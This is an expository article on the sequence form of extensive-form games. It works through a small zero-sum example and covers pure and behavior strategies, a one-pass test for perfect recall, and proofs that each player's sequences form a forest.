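# The sequence form of extensive-form games: player sequences, their prefix order and the forest it forms

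## Game trees, information sets and strategies

Game theory is the mathematical study of how decision makers, called players, act when their actions affect one another. Bonanno (2015) traces its beginnings to the mathematicians Ernst Zermelo and John von Neumann in the early twentieth century, and its breakthrough to the 1944 book that von Neumann wrote with Oskar Morgenstern. In many games, such as poker or a negotiation, players move in turn, learn something about what the others have done, and move again.

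The sequence form represents an extensive-form game so that a computer can solve it efficiently. It describes each player by the sequences of moves the player can make during play, whereas the older method lists every complete plan for the whole game. The sequence form can be much smaller because of how players plan their moves in a game tree. According to von Stengel's *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games* (1999), Romanovskii (1962), Selten (1988), Koller and Megiddo (1992) and von Stengel (1996) arrived at the idea independently.

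### The game tree

The extensive form represents a game as a tree. Play starts at the root. Each node that is not a leaf belongs to one player, who chooses one of its outgoing edges, called moves or actions. Play ends at a leaf, where each player receives a payoff, a number that measures how much the player values that outcome. Payoffs need not be money. Bonanno gives the example of a television show in which two contestants each choose to split or to steal a prize of $100,000. A greedy contestant and a fair-minded one face the same rules and the same possible winnings, but they have different payoffs because they rank the outcomes differently.

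At some nodes, chance determines the next move according to a fixed probability distribution that the players know, as when a dealer shuffles and deals. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, treats chance as an additional, fictitious player with no stake in the outcome.

Players often do not know exactly where in the tree they are. Harold Kuhn introduced information sets in 1953 to model this. An information set I is a set of decision nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. All nodes in I must have the same set of actions, written A(I), because otherwise the player could tell them apart by the actions available. If every information set contains a single node, the game has perfect information, as chess does.

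Kuhn poker, a small game that Kuhn devised in 1950, illustrates information sets. Each of two players puts in a dollar and receives one card from a deck of Jack, Queen and King, and a single round of betting follows. A player who opens the betting with the Queen does not know whether the opponent holds the Jack or the King, so the two corresponding nodes form one information set. If the dealer secretly showed this player the opponent's card, the information set would split in two, although every move and payoff would stay the same.

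Information sets can also represent simultaneous moves. Strass (2026), in *Games with Missing Information*, models a penalty kick as a tree in which the keeper jumps first and the kicker shoots second. Because the kicker does not see the jump, the kicker's two nodes lie in one information set, and the order of moves in the tree gives neither player an advantage.

### A worked game

A small two-player game illustrates these notions. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel published it in 1994 with different labels for the moves. The game is zero-sum, so player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains, and each leaf needs only one number.

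```
chance
├─ 0.4: the game ends, payoff 5
├─ 0.2: branch 1, player 1 at 1a
│       ├─ L: 5
│       └─ R: player 2 at 2a
│             ├─ p: player 1 at 1b
│             │     ├─ U: 10
│             │     └─ V: 15
│             └─ q: player 1 at 1b
│                   ├─ U: 20
│                   └─ V: −5
├─ 0.2: branch 2, player 1 at 1c
│       ├─ C: 10
│       └─ D: 20
└─ 0.2: branch 3, player 1 at 1c
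        ├─ C: player 2 at 2b
        │     ├─ s: 20
        │     └─ t: 50
        └─ D: player 2 at 2b
              ├─ s: 30
              └─ t: 15
```

The tree has 21 nodes, of which 12 are leaves. The labels 1a, 1b, 1c, 2a and 2b mark information sets, and a label that occurs twice marks two nodes that the player cannot distinguish. At 1b, player 1 knows that the earlier move was R but has not seen whether player 2 answered with p or q. At 1c, player 1 knows only that the game is in branch 2 or branch 3, with equal probability. In branch 2, D gives player 1 a higher payoff than C. In branch 3, the better move depends on player 2, who chooses between s and t at 2b without having seen player 1's move.

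### Pure strategies and the normal form

A pure strategy fixes one action at each of the player's information sets. *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) defines the set of pure strategies as the product of the action sets A(I) over all the player's information sets I. Player 1 has three information sets with two actions each, and so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pure strategies. Player 2 has 2 × 2 = 4. The string RUC means playing R at 1a, U at 1b and C at 1c.

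Once both players have fixed a pure strategy, only chance remains open. The expected payoff is then the average of the leaf payoffs that can still occur, weighted by their chance probabilities. Take RUC against ps. With probability 0.4 the game ends at once with payoff 5. In branch 1 the moves R, p and U lead to 10, in branch 2 the move C leads to 10, and in branch 3 the moves C and s lead to 20. The expected payoff is

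0.4 · 5 + 0.2 · 10 + 0.2 · 10 + 0.2 · 20 = 10.

The same calculation for all 32 pairs of plans yields the normal form of the game, also known as the strategic form:

| | ps | pt | qs | qt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUC | 9 | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| LVC | 9 | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| LUD | 13 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| LVD | 13 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| RUC | 10 | 16 | 12 | 18 |
| RUD | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| RVC | 11 | 17 | 7 | 13 |
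| RVD | 15 | 12 | 11 | 8 |

The rows LUC and LVC are identical, and so are LUD and LVD. A player who chooses L at 1a never arrives at 1b, so the choice between U and V there makes no difference. The reduced normal form merges such plans. A reduced pure strategy chooses an action only at those information sets that the player's own earlier choices leave reachable. With a star in place of the missing choice, the table shrinks to six rows:

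| | ps | pt | qs | qt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∗C | 9 | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| L∗D | 13 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| RUC | 10 | 16 | 12 | 18 |
| RUD | 14 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| RVC | 11 | 17 | 7 | 13 |
| RVD | 15 | 12 | 11 | 8 |

Player 2 still has four columns. Only chance and player 1's moves determine whether play reaches 2a or 2b, so no combination of player 2's moves is redundant.

### Mixed strategies, equilibrium and value

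With a fixed plan, player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 11 by playing RUD. Every other row contains an entry of 10 or less. Player 2 can hold player 1 to at most 15 by playing ps, and every other column contains an entry of 16 or more. Because 11 is less than 15, whichever pair of fixed plans the players choose, at least one of them gains by switching.

Randomization closes the gap. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies: the player draws a complete plan before the game starts and then follows it. Let M be the payoff table, μ(i) the probability with which player 1 draws row i, and ν(j) the probability with which player 2 draws column j. The expected payoff to player 1 is

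Σᵢ Σⱼ μ(i) M(i, j) ν(j).

For fixed ν this expression is linear in μ, and for fixed μ it is linear in ν.

A best response is a strategy that achieves the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the opponent. Because expected payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities, a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy to which it assigns positive probability is a best response. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has one. The proof maps each combination of mixed strategies to the set of combinations of best responses to it. By the same linearity, this set is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. The mapping is also continuous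 in a suitable sense, so Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that some combination belongs to its own set and is therefore an equilibrium.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the maxmin payoff is the largest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee whatever player 2 does, and the minmax payoff is the smallest expected payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the two are always equal in mixed strategies, and this common payoff is the value of the game. Nash observed that for these games the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to the minimax theorem, and that all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs. Solving a zero-sum game therefore means finding its value and a strategy for each player that secures it. The value of the worked game is 13.

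### How fast the table grows

A table of six rows is easy to handle, but its size depends on the number of combinations of moves, which grows much faster than the tree. Von Stengel's lecture slides *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* give an example in which player 2 opens with one of ℓ moves and player 1, who sees the move, replies with one of two actions. The tree has 3ℓ + 1 nodes, and player 1 has ℓ information sets and 2^ℓ pure strategies. With 20 information sets, the tree has 61 nodes and player 1 has 2^20 = 1,048,576 pure strategies. With 30 information sets, player 1 has more than one billion.

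The reduced normal form does not help here, because player 1 moves only once in any play and every combination of replies is a distinct plan. Von Stengel calls such information sets parallel, meaning that the player's own earlier moves do not distinguish them. They arise whenever a player learns something about a move by chance or by an opponent, which happens in almost every game of interest. In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player has two information sets for each possible card, one for choosing between checking and betting and one for choosing between folding and calling if the opponent bets after a check. With three cards this makes 2^6 = 64 pure strategies. Reduction leaves only three plans per card (bet, check then fold, or check then call), or 3^3 = 27 in total. With thirteen ranks, there are 67,108,864 pure strategies and 1,594,323 reduced ones.

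Solving self-contained parts of the tree separately does not always avoid exponential growth in the number of strategies. Von Stengel's slides give an example of a tree that has no such parts and in which the number of moves at each node stays bounded, but the number of reduced strategies grows exponentially in roughly the square root of the number of nodes.

For decades this growth limited the practical use of game trees, although they are convenient for modelling. It is an obstacle to writing out the full table, which some methods avoid without making the normal form smaller. In 1972 Robert Wilson described an algorithm that generates pure strategies from the tree only when the computation needs them, and Koller and Megiddo later showed how to keep their number small. Farina rejects as unfounded the long-held belief that computation with the normal form is infeasible, since a learning algorithm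 called optimistic multiplicative weights can run on it exactly in polynomial time.

### Behavior strategies

Players of real games usually decide, and perhaps randomize, when their turn comes rather than following a complete plan made in advance. A behavior strategy models this by assigning to each information set I of the player a separate probability distribution over A(I). Thompson (1952), in the RAND Corporation memorandum *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, credits the notion to Kuhn and gives two reasons to study it. The first is that the "player" may be a team whose members cannot agree on a common plan between plays, as with partners in a card game. The second, which Thompson thought probably more important, is that it can be considerably easier to solve a game in behavior strategies and then construct a mixed solution from the result.

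Behavior strategies need few numbers. In the worked game, the probabilities of L, U and C describe a behavior strategy of player 1, because the probabilities of R, V and D follow from them. Player 2 needs two probabilities. A mixed strategy over the normal form takes seven independent numbers for player 1 and three for player 2. For a player with 20 two-action information sets, a behavior strategy takes 20 numbers and a mixed strategy takes 1,048,575.

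Much of the information in a mixed strategy is redundant. Suppose player 2 tosses a coin and plays ps on heads and qt on tails. If player 2 instead tosses one coin at 2a to choose between p and q and another at 2b to choose between s and t, each of the four columns is played with probability ¼. Both mixed strategies give the same expected payoff in every row of the table, for instance 14 against RUC and 13.5 against RUD, because no play of the game visits both 2a and 2b, so the correlation between the two choices has no effect. Kuhn proved that a mixed strategy can always be replaced in this way by independent random choices at each information set if the player has perfect recall, that is, never forgets their own earlier moves or what they knew when they made them. Thompson proved the converse, and Foo and Schipper (2025) state Kuhn's theorem as an equivalence.

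The price for this economy appears in the payoff function. Write β(a) for the probability with which player 1 chooses action a, and γ(b) for the probability with which player 2 chooses b. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities of all moves on the path to it, chance moves included. Summing over the twelve leaves of the worked game, the expected payoff is

2 + β(L) + 2β(R)β(U)γ(p) + 3β(R)β(V)γ(p) + 4β(R)β(U)γ(q) − β(R)β(V)γ(q)
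+ 2β(C) + 4β(D) + 4β(C)γ(s) + 10β(C)γ(t) + 6β(D)γ(s) + 3β(D)γ(t).

Each term in the second line contains at most one probability of each player, so the line is linear in β for fixed γ and linear in γ for fixed β. But four terms in the first line contain a product of two variables of player 1, either β(R)β(U) or β(R)β(V). These products arise because player 1 moves twice on the way to the same leaf. In a longer game, a single term can contain ten or twenty variables of one player.

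A simple case shows the damage. Let player 2 always play q, and let r = β(R) and u = β(U). The expected payoff to player 1 within branch 1 is

5(1 − r) + r(20u − 5(1 − u)) = 5 + r(25u − 10).

At r = 0 and u = 0, player 1 receives 5. When u is below 0.4, any increase in r lowers the payoff, and when r is 0, changing u has no effect. A procedure that looks for small improvements therefore stops at 5, although r = 1 and u = 1 would yield 20. The payoff function has a local maximum that is not global, which cannot happen with a linear function on a convex set.

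The cause appears when player 1 averages the two strategies. If player 1 tosses a fair coin to choose between the plans LV and RU, the expected payoff is ½ · 5 + ½ · 20 = 12.5. Averaging the behavior probabilities instead gives r = ½ and u = ½, and an expected payoff of only 6.25. Player 1 always plays U after R under the coin toss, but with the averaged probabilities plays V after R half the time and then loses 5. The probability of playing R and then U is ½ under the coin toss, which is the average of its values under the two plans, but only ¼ under the averaged behavior strategy.

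A better description of a player's strategies would have a number of variables that grows in proportion to the size of the tree, as with behavior strategies. It would also make the expected payoff linear in each player's variables when the opponent's are fixed, as in the normal form.

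## Listing a player's sequences and testing for perfect recall

The payoff function is nonlinear in behavior strategies because it contains products such as β(R)β(U), which multiply the probabilities of a player's own moves along a path. The sequence form assigns one variable to each such sequence of moves, so setting it up starts with listing each player's sequences. The method works only under perfect recall, which means that all nodes in an information set are preceded by the same sequence of moves by the player who moves there. A single pass through the tree lists the sequences and tests for perfect recall.

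### A player's own moves on a path

For a player i and a node h, let σᵢ(h) be the string of player i's own moves on the path from the root to h. Each move enters the string as a pair (I, a), where I is the information set at which player i moved and a is the action taken there. The moves of chance and of the other players do not appear. Neither does anything that player i does at h itself, since that comes later. The strings follow from three rules:

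- At the root, σᵢ is the empty sequence ∅.
- If player i moves at h, in information set I, and action a leads from h to h′, then σᵢ(h′) is σᵢ(h) followed by (I, a).
- If chance or another player moves at h, then σᵢ(h′) = σᵢ(h).

A sequence of player i is any string that these rules produce at some node of the tree.

In the worked game, play reaches one leaf of branch 1, with payoff 15, after player 1 chooses R, player 2 chooses p and player 1 chooses V. At this leaf, player 1's string is (1a, R)(1b, V) and player 2's string is (2a, p). At the leaf where chance ends the game immediately, both players' strings are ∅. Each action label in this game occurs at only one information set, so we can shorten (1a, R)(1b, V) to RV.

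### The test

Player i has perfect recall if σᵢ(h) = σᵢ(h′) for every pair of nodes h and h′ in the same information set of player i. A game has perfect recall if all its players do. Farina, Celli and colleagues explain in *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2021) that if the sequences differed, a player who remembered their own actions could tell the two nodes apart.

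Lecturers often teach the same test under another name. Voorneveld's *Extensive form games* (2015) defines a player's experience as the chronological list of the information sets the player has met and the actions taken there. The "experience record" in Nebel and Mattmüller's *Game Theory* also includes the information set at which the player is about to move. All nodes of that set share this last entry, so it does not change the test's outcome.

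A program can run the test in one walk through the tree. It carries one string per player, stores the mover's string at each information set on the first visit, and compares on later visits. For two players, the walk begins with visit(root, ∅, ∅):

```
visit(node h, strings s1, s2):
    if h is a leaf:
        return
    if chance moves at h:
        visit each successor of h with s1 and s2 unchanged
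        return
    let i be the player who moves at h
    let I be the information set that contains h
    if I has no stored string:
        store si at I
    else if the string stored at I differs from si:
        report that player i lacks perfect recall at I
    for each action a at I:
        visit the successor of h after a, with (I, a) appended to si
```

The worked game has eight nodes at which a player moves. The walk meets them in this order:

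| Node | Information set | Mover's string | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| branch 1 | 1a | ∅ | store |
| branch 1, after R | 2a | ∅ | store |
| branch 1, after R and p | 1b | R | store |
| branch 1, after R and q | 1b | R | compare: equal |
| branch 2 | 1c | ∅ | store |
| branch 3 | 1c | ∅ | compare: equal |
| branch 3, after C | 2b | ∅ | store |
| branch 3, after D | 2b | ∅ | compare: equal |

Both players have perfect recall. If 1b and 1c had been one information set, the walk would have stored R there in branch 1 and found ∅ in branch 2, so the test would have failed.

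In a deep game the strings grow long, but the program only needs to compare their last pairs. Suppose all comparisons so far have agreed and two nodes have the same last pair (J, a). Both paths then pass through J, at nodes the walk has already visited. Because the comparisons at J agreed, the strings at those earlier nodes also have the same last pair, or are both empty. Repeating the argument leads back to ∅ on both paths at the same step, so the whole strings are equal. Each decision node needs one comparison of fixed size, so the running time is proportional to the number of nodes.

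A game also fails the test if any path visits the same information set twice. At the second visit the player's string is longer by at least one pair, so it cannot equal the stored one. Kuhn's definition of a game ruled out such paths. Isbell dropped this restriction in 1957, as Hillas and Kvasov recount in *Backward Induction in Games Without Perfect Recall*. He called games that satisfy it linear and the wider class nonlinear. Piccione and Rubinstein later made the nonlinear case well known as absent-mindedness. Every game with perfect recall is linear, but a linear game can still lack perfect recall.

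### Other definitions of perfect recall

Perfect recall has several definitions that do not use strings. In *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger remarked that little effort had gone into showing that these definitions are equivalent, and proved that four of them are.

Kuhn's 1953 definition of perfect recall uses pure strategies. A node is possible under a pure strategy π of player i if play can reach it when player i follows π, for some moves by everyone else. Kuhn required that if one node of an information set is possible under π, all its nodes are. For example, both nodes of 1b are possible under RUC, and neither is possible under LUC.

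Selten's 1975 definition of perfect recall compares paths directly, and Hillas and Kvasov consider it perhaps closer to the intuitive idea. Let x and y be two nodes in one information set, and let x′ be an earlier node of the same player on the path to x. Then the path to y must contain a node y′ in the same information set as x′, and the player must take the same action at x′ and y′ along these paths.

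Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger restate Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 definition of perfect recall as follows. If some node of an information set I comes after a node x′ of the same player, then exactly one of the choices available at x′ must contain every play that passes through I.

Perea's 2001 definition is the closest to the string test. It requires the paths to any two nodes of an information set to contain the same collection of the player's own choices. The collection is unordered, but if the condition holds at every information set, the order must match too. All paths to an information set K then contain the same number of the player's earlier moves, so a pair (K, b) has the same position in every string that contains it. Two strings made of the same pairs are therefore identical.

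Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that Kuhn's condition implies Selten's, that Selten's implies Osborne and Rubinstein's, and that Osborne and Rubinstein's implies Kuhn's. Perea's version follows as a corollary. The result also covers games that never end and games in which a player chooses from a continuum of actions, whereas Kuhn considered only finite games.

In a finite game, a node h is possible under π exactly when π prescribes every pair in σᵢ(h). If all nodes of an information set have the same string, then they are either all possible under π or all impossible, as Kuhn's condition requires. Conversely, suppose that h and h′ lie in one information set and a pair (J, a) occurs in σᵢ(h′) but not in σᵢ(h). Player i can then follow σᵢ(h) and choose some action other than a at J. This makes h possible and h′ impossible, which violates Kuhn's condition.

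The converse requires J to offer at least two actions. If J offers only one, a player who later forgets having been there fails the string test but satisfies Kuhn's condition, because no strategy can avoid the forced move. This case cannot arise in the theorem, whose framework admits only choices that rule out some outcome. Anyone who applies the string test to an actual tree should first remove the forced moves, which do not affect any player's options.

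Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger also gave a new characterization of perfect recall, which treats each action at an information set as the set of plays that can still follow it. A game has perfect recall if and only if any two such sets of the same player are either disjoint or nested. In the worked game, four leaves can follow R. The two with payoffs 10 and 20 can follow U, and the two with payoffs 15 and −5 can follow V. The sets for U and V therefore lie inside the set for R, while the sets for L, C and D are disjoint from these and from one another. This nesting matches the prefix order of the sequences.

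### Three independent requirements

Perfect recall sounds like a single demand on memory, but Ritzberger (1999), in *Recall in extensive form games*, decomposed it into an ordering of the information sets and two conditions against forgetting. None of these implies the others, and each has its own trace in the strings:

- Players never forget what they did. If this fails, two strings that lead to the same information set can contain different actions at the same earlier one, such as (J, a) in one string and (J, b) in the other.
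- Players never forget what they knew. If this fails, the strings can pass through different earlier information sets J and K. The player could tell J from K at the time but no longer knows which of them occurred.
- Past and future have an unambiguous meaning for each player. This fails if J comes before K in one play and K comes before J in another.

The distinction bears on whether a rational player must have perfect recall. Ritzberger (1997) argued in an earlier working paper, *Perfect Recall*, that rationality does not imply the ordering of information sets, and so need not imply perfect recall. Once the information sets are partially ordered, however, perfect recall arguably does follow from rationality. A player who remembers everything would use past observations and choices to rule out some nodes of an information set, so the modeller should have drawn a smaller set.

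Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger later took the firmer view that a game without perfect recall fails, in a sense, to represent rational behavior properly, so perfect recall appears mandatory. This is persuasive when each player is one person, but less so when a player stands for a team, as in the partnerships Thompson had in mind. Two partners in a card game can each reason flawlessly, yet if they are treated as one player, that player can "forget" one partner's cards when the other moves.

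### Naming a sequence by its last pair

With perfect recall, the player who moves at an information set I has the same sequence at every node of I, called the parent sequence σ(I). Taking action a there extends it to σ(I) followed by (I, a). The last pair therefore identifies the whole sequence, because I determines σ(I), the last pair of σ(I) gives the player's previous information set, and so on back to ∅. In the worked game, σ(1b) = (1a, R) and σ(1a) = ∅, so the pair (1b, U) can only mean the sequence RU.

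Each pair names one sequence, and only ∅ has no last pair. The number of sequences of player i is therefore

1 + Σ |A(I)|,

where the sum runs over player i's information sets. Without perfect recall the formula can undercount, because different strings can end in the same pair.

For the worked game the formula gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 sequences for player 1 and 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 for player 2:

| Player | Sequence | Last pair | Parent sequence |
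|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ | none | none |
| 1 | L | (1a, L) | ∅ |
| 1 | R | (1a, R) | ∅ |
| 1 | RU | (1b, U) | R |
| 1 | RV | (1b, V) | R |
| 1 | C | (1c, C) | ∅ |
| 1 | D | (1c, D) | ∅ |
| 2 | ∅ | none | none |
| 2 | p | (2a, p) | ∅ |
| 2 | q | (2a, q) | ∅ |
| 2 | s | (2b, s) | ∅ |
| 2 | t | (2b, t) | ∅ |

This game is too small for the list to save anything, since player 1 has seven sequences and six reduced pure strategies, and player 2 has five sequences and four pure strategies. The list becomes an advantage in larger games, because the formula adds the numbers of actions while the normal form multiplies them. In Kuhn poker, the first player has six information sets with two actions each, which give 13 sequences and 27 reduced strategies. With thirteen ranks instead of three, the numbers are 53 and 1,594,323.

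A player has at most n sequences in any game tree with n nodes. Every sequence other than ∅ ends with a move, every move is an edge of the tree, and the tree has n − 1 edges.

### Notations in the literature

Von Stengel writes a sequence as a string of moves, and attaches a move c at information set h to the parent sequence σ_h to obtain σ_h c. Farina and colleagues write the pair (j, a) for action a at information set j and add ∅ as a special element. In a set of lecture notes, Farina (2021), in *Representation of strategies in tree-form decision spaces*, uses the same pairs but leaves ∅ out of the list. For the worked game the three conventions look like this:

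| Source | Sequence RU | Parent of an information set | Entries listed for player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Stengel | RU | σ_h | 7, including ∅ |
| Farina and colleagues | (1b, U) | σ⁽¹⁾(j) | 7, including ∅ |
| Farina | 1bU | p_j | 6, without ∅ |

Strings make sense even before perfect recall has been checked, and they are needed to test for it. They also make it easy to see when one sequence is a prefix of another. However, they get long in deep games, and they require action labels that differ between information sets. Von Stengel's convention avoids the length in practice, since σ_h c needs only a reference to the parent sequence and one more move.

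A pair has the same size however long the game is, and it remains unambiguous when labels repeat. A computer program can number the pairs and store one parent for each information set. However, a pair identifies a sequence only if the player has perfect recall. In their example, Farina and colleagues number all of player 1's actions from 1 to 8, so they can write (B, 3) as "3". Player 1 has four information sets with two actions each, which gives nine sequences including ∅.

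Including ∅ is optional, but it simplifies the later formulas. Farina notes that including it, with the fixed value 1, avoids a separate case for information sets where the player has no earlier move. Including ∅ also provides an index for leaves that play reaches before the player has moved, such as the one with probability 0.4 in the worked game.

Farina's lecture omits ∅ because it builds the set of strategies from the bottom of the tree upwards. The tree is one player's decision problem, extracted from the game, in which the player either acts or observes a signal, such as a card. Where the player observes a signal, the lecture concatenates the strategy vectors for the separate continuations. In the worked game, the entries for L, R, RU and RV form one block and those for C and D another. If each block had its own ∅, joining them would require merging the duplicates.

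### Common mistakes

The most obvious mistake is to include the moves of chance or the opponents in a player's string. At 1b, player 1 would then have the strings Rp and Rq, and the test would fail although player 1 has forgotten nothing. Every node of a tree has a different path from the root, so if the strings include all moves, every information set with more than one node fails and only games with perfect information pass.

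Reusing action labels without naming the information set has the opposite effect and hides differences. For the first player in Kuhn poker, bare labels give only five sequences (∅, check, bet, check–fold and check–call) instead of 13. This list cannot represent a strategy that bets more often with the King than with the Queen. Bare labels can also make a faulty game pass the test. If the modeller merged the three information sets after a check, so that the player no longer knew the card, the string would still be "check" at every node in the merged set. If each action is paired with its information set, the three strings differ and the game correctly fails the test.

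A list of only the sequences found at the leaves can be incomplete. In the worked game, player 1's sequence R occurs at no leaf, because after playing R, player 1 always moves again at 1b before play ends. The list then has six sequences for player 1 instead of seven and lacks the parent of RU and RV.

Counting sequences per node instead of per information set makes the list too long. Player 1 has two nodes at 1b and two at 1c, so counting moves in the tree gives 11 sequences instead of seven. For player 2, it gives seven instead of five. A player with a separate sequence at each node can act on information the player lacks in the original game. If only player 1 has this advantage, the value of the worked game rises from 13 to 14⅓. If both players have it, the game has perfect information, with branch 1 worth 15 and branches 2 and 3 worth 20 each. The value is then 2 + 0.2 · (15 + 20 + 20)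 = 13, the same as in the original game. Since a wrong list can still give the correct value, comparing the number of sequences with 1 + Σ |A(I)| is a safer check.

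## Ordering the sequences and proving that they form a forest

An order on the sequences records how they depend on one another, which a list does not show. In the worked game, player 1 can play RU only by playing R first, so RU cannot be more probable than R. The choice between C and D affects neither. Under perfect recall the order is a forest: every sequence except ∅ directly extends exactly one other, and all actions at an information set extend the same one. A player's information sets also form a forest.

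### Two orders and the definition of a forest

Let σ and τ be sequences of the same player, written as strings of pairs. Then σ is a prefix of τ if τ starts with σ, and a proper prefix, written σ ≺ τ, if τ also contains at least one further pair. In the worked game, ∅ ≺ R ≺ RU, but L and R are incomparable because neither string starts with the other.

For two information sets I and J of the same player, I ≺ J means that a node of I comes before at least one node of J on a path from the root. In the worked game, the only such relation among player 1's information sets is 1a ≺ 1b.

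A relation ≺ is a partial order if it is irreflexive (no element precedes itself) and transitive (ρ ≺ σ and σ ≺ τ imply ρ ≺ τ). A chain is a set in which any two elements are comparable. A finite partially ordered set is a forest if, for every element, the elements that precede it form a chain.

This definition is equivalent to requiring that no element has more than one immediate predecessor, meaning a predecessor with no other element in between. If the predecessors of x form a chain, only the last of them can be immediate. Conversely, suppose that no element has two immediate predecessors, and let p be the immediate predecessor of x. Every other predecessor of x then precedes p. The same holds for p and its own immediate predecessor, and so on, so the predecessors of x form a chain.

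In graph theory a forest is a graph with no cycles. This condition is weaker than the one for orders because it ignores the direction of the lines. If a and b both directly precede c but neither precedes the other, the graph a–c–b has no cycle, yet the order is not a forest.

### The proof for sequences

The proof takes four steps.

1. The prefix relation is a partial order. No string is shorter than itself, so σ ≺ σ never holds. If ρ ≺ σ and σ ≺ τ, then τ starts with σ, and σ starts with ρ. Hence τ starts with ρ, and ρ is shorter than τ.
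2. Every prefix of a sequence is itself a sequence. Take a node h at which the player's string has k pairs, and walk from the root to h. Immediately after the player's j-th move, the string consists of the first j pairs, so a node of the tree produces this prefix.
3. The prefixes of one string form a chain. If two prefixes of τ have j and k pairs, with j < k, they are the first j and the first k pairs of τ. The shorter one is a prefix of the longer one.
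4. Every sequence except ∅ has exactly one immediate predecessor. Deleting the last pair of τ leaves a string that is a sequence by step 2. Any other proper prefix of τ is shorter still, and by step 3 it is a prefix of that string.

None of these steps uses perfect recall. In any finite game tree, each player's strings form a tree with root ∅, even if the player forgets everything. Perfect recall is needed when a pair (K, c) replaces a whole string, as in the sequence form. Without it, a player can reach the information set K with several different strings. The set K then occurs at several places in the tree of strings, and (K, c) stands for several strings with different predecessors.

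With perfect recall, (K, c) identifies exactly one sequence. Its immediate predecessor is the parent sequence σ(K), which is the same for every action at K, so the sequences that end with an action at K are siblings.

Farina and colleagues define the order directly on pairs. ∅ precedes every other sequence, and (J, a) ≺ (K, b) holds if the player's actions on the way to K include a at J. They state without proof that perfect recall makes this order a forest. The proof above also covers their order, because the two orders agree. If the player takes a at J on the way to K, then σ(K) contains (J, a), and the part of σ(K) up to and including this pair is a sequence that ends in (J, a). Under perfect recall only one sequence ends in (J, a), so the sequence for (J, a) is a prefix of σ(K) and therefore a proper prefix of the sequence for (K, b). Conversely, if the sequence for (J, a) is a proper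 prefix of the sequence for (K, b), then (J, a) occurs in σ(K).

### The proof for information sets

Suppose that I ≺ J, so the path to some node h of J passes through I, where the player takes an action a. The player's string at h then contains the pair (I, a). By perfect recall, every other node of J has the same string, so every path to J passes through I, and the player takes a there.

The forest property follows in three short arguments:

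- No information set precedes itself. If I ≺ I held, some path would visit I twice, which perfect recall rules out.
- The relation is transitive. Let I ≺ J and J ≺ K. Some path to K passes through a node h of J. Since every path to J passes through I, the path to h does so too, and the path to K continues from there.
- The predecessors of K form a chain. If I and J are two different information sets that both precede K, every path to K visits both of them. Take any such path. It visits one of the two first, say I, and this gives I ≺ J.

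Transitivity can fail for a player without perfect recall. Suppose chance tosses a coin. After heads the player moves at I and then at J, and after tails the player moves at J and then at K. Then I ≺ J and J ≺ K, but no path leads from I to K.

Liu (2019) concludes in *Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure* that, with perfect recall, each of a player's information sets has either no predecessor or a unique immediate predecessor, with a unique action there that leads to it. The sequence form needs this property. For an information set J, the last pair of σ(J) contains this predecessor and action. If σ(J) = ∅, then J is a root of the forest.

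The two orders are related in that (I, a) ≺ (J, b) exactly when I ≺ J and a is the action at I that leads to J. The order on information sets therefore carries less information. It places 1b after 1a but does not record that player 1 gets there by R rather than L.

All this concerns the information sets of a single player. Liu applies the same definition of "before" to all players at once, and the resulting relation can fail to be an order even if everyone has perfect recall. For example, a coin toss might decide which of two players moves first, with each player moving exactly once and neither learning the result of the toss. Each player has a single information set and reaches it with the string ∅, so both have perfect recall. But player 1's information set comes before player 2's after heads and after it after tails. Liu mentions a famous example of information sets that come before each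 other in this way, named after Kuhn, McKinsey and Shapley.

This is a serious obstacle for some methods. Liu studies the backward dominance procedure, an algorithm that generalizes backward induction. It eliminates strategies at one information set by looking at the information sets that come after it, whoever moves there, so it cannot start if two information sets each come after the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original model of games avoided the problem because it required all nodes of an information set to lie at the same depth in the tree. Kuhn dropped this requirement. The sequence form does not need it, because it orders each player's information sets separately.

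### One tree or several

*Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (Rapsch, 2024) defines a tree as a forest in which any two elements have a common predecessor, where each element counts as a predecessor of itself. Rapsch also recalls the lemma that every forest splits in exactly one way into trees such that comparable elements lie in the same tree. In a finite forest, each of these trees has a root.

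Whether a player's sequences form one tree or several depends only on whether the list includes ∅. Since ∅ is a prefix of every sequence, including it yields a single tree. Without it, each action at a root information set starts a tree of its own. Player 1 in the worked game has two root information sets, 1a and 1c, with two actions each, and so four trees of non-empty sequences:

```
Information sets        Non-empty sequences

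1a                      L
└─ 1b
                        R
1c                      ├─ RU
                        └─ RV

                        C

                        D
```

Player 1's information sets form two trees, one with 1a above 1b and one with 1c alone. Player 2's information sets 2a and 2b form two single-node trees, and the non-empty sequences p, q, s and t form four. The sequences form a forest with or without ∅, because including ∅ joins them into a single tree, which is also a forest.

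The drawing of the sequences omits one thing. With ∅ on top, L, R, C and D are all its direct successors, and nothing shows whether player 1 picks one of four actions at a single information set or makes two separate choices between two actions. The grouping has to come from the information sets, and a drawing that alternates between the two kinds of object supplies it:

```
∅
├─ at 1a
│  ├─ L
│  └─ R
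│     └─ at 1b
│        ├─ RU
│        └─ RV
└─ at 1c
   ├─ C
   └─ D
```

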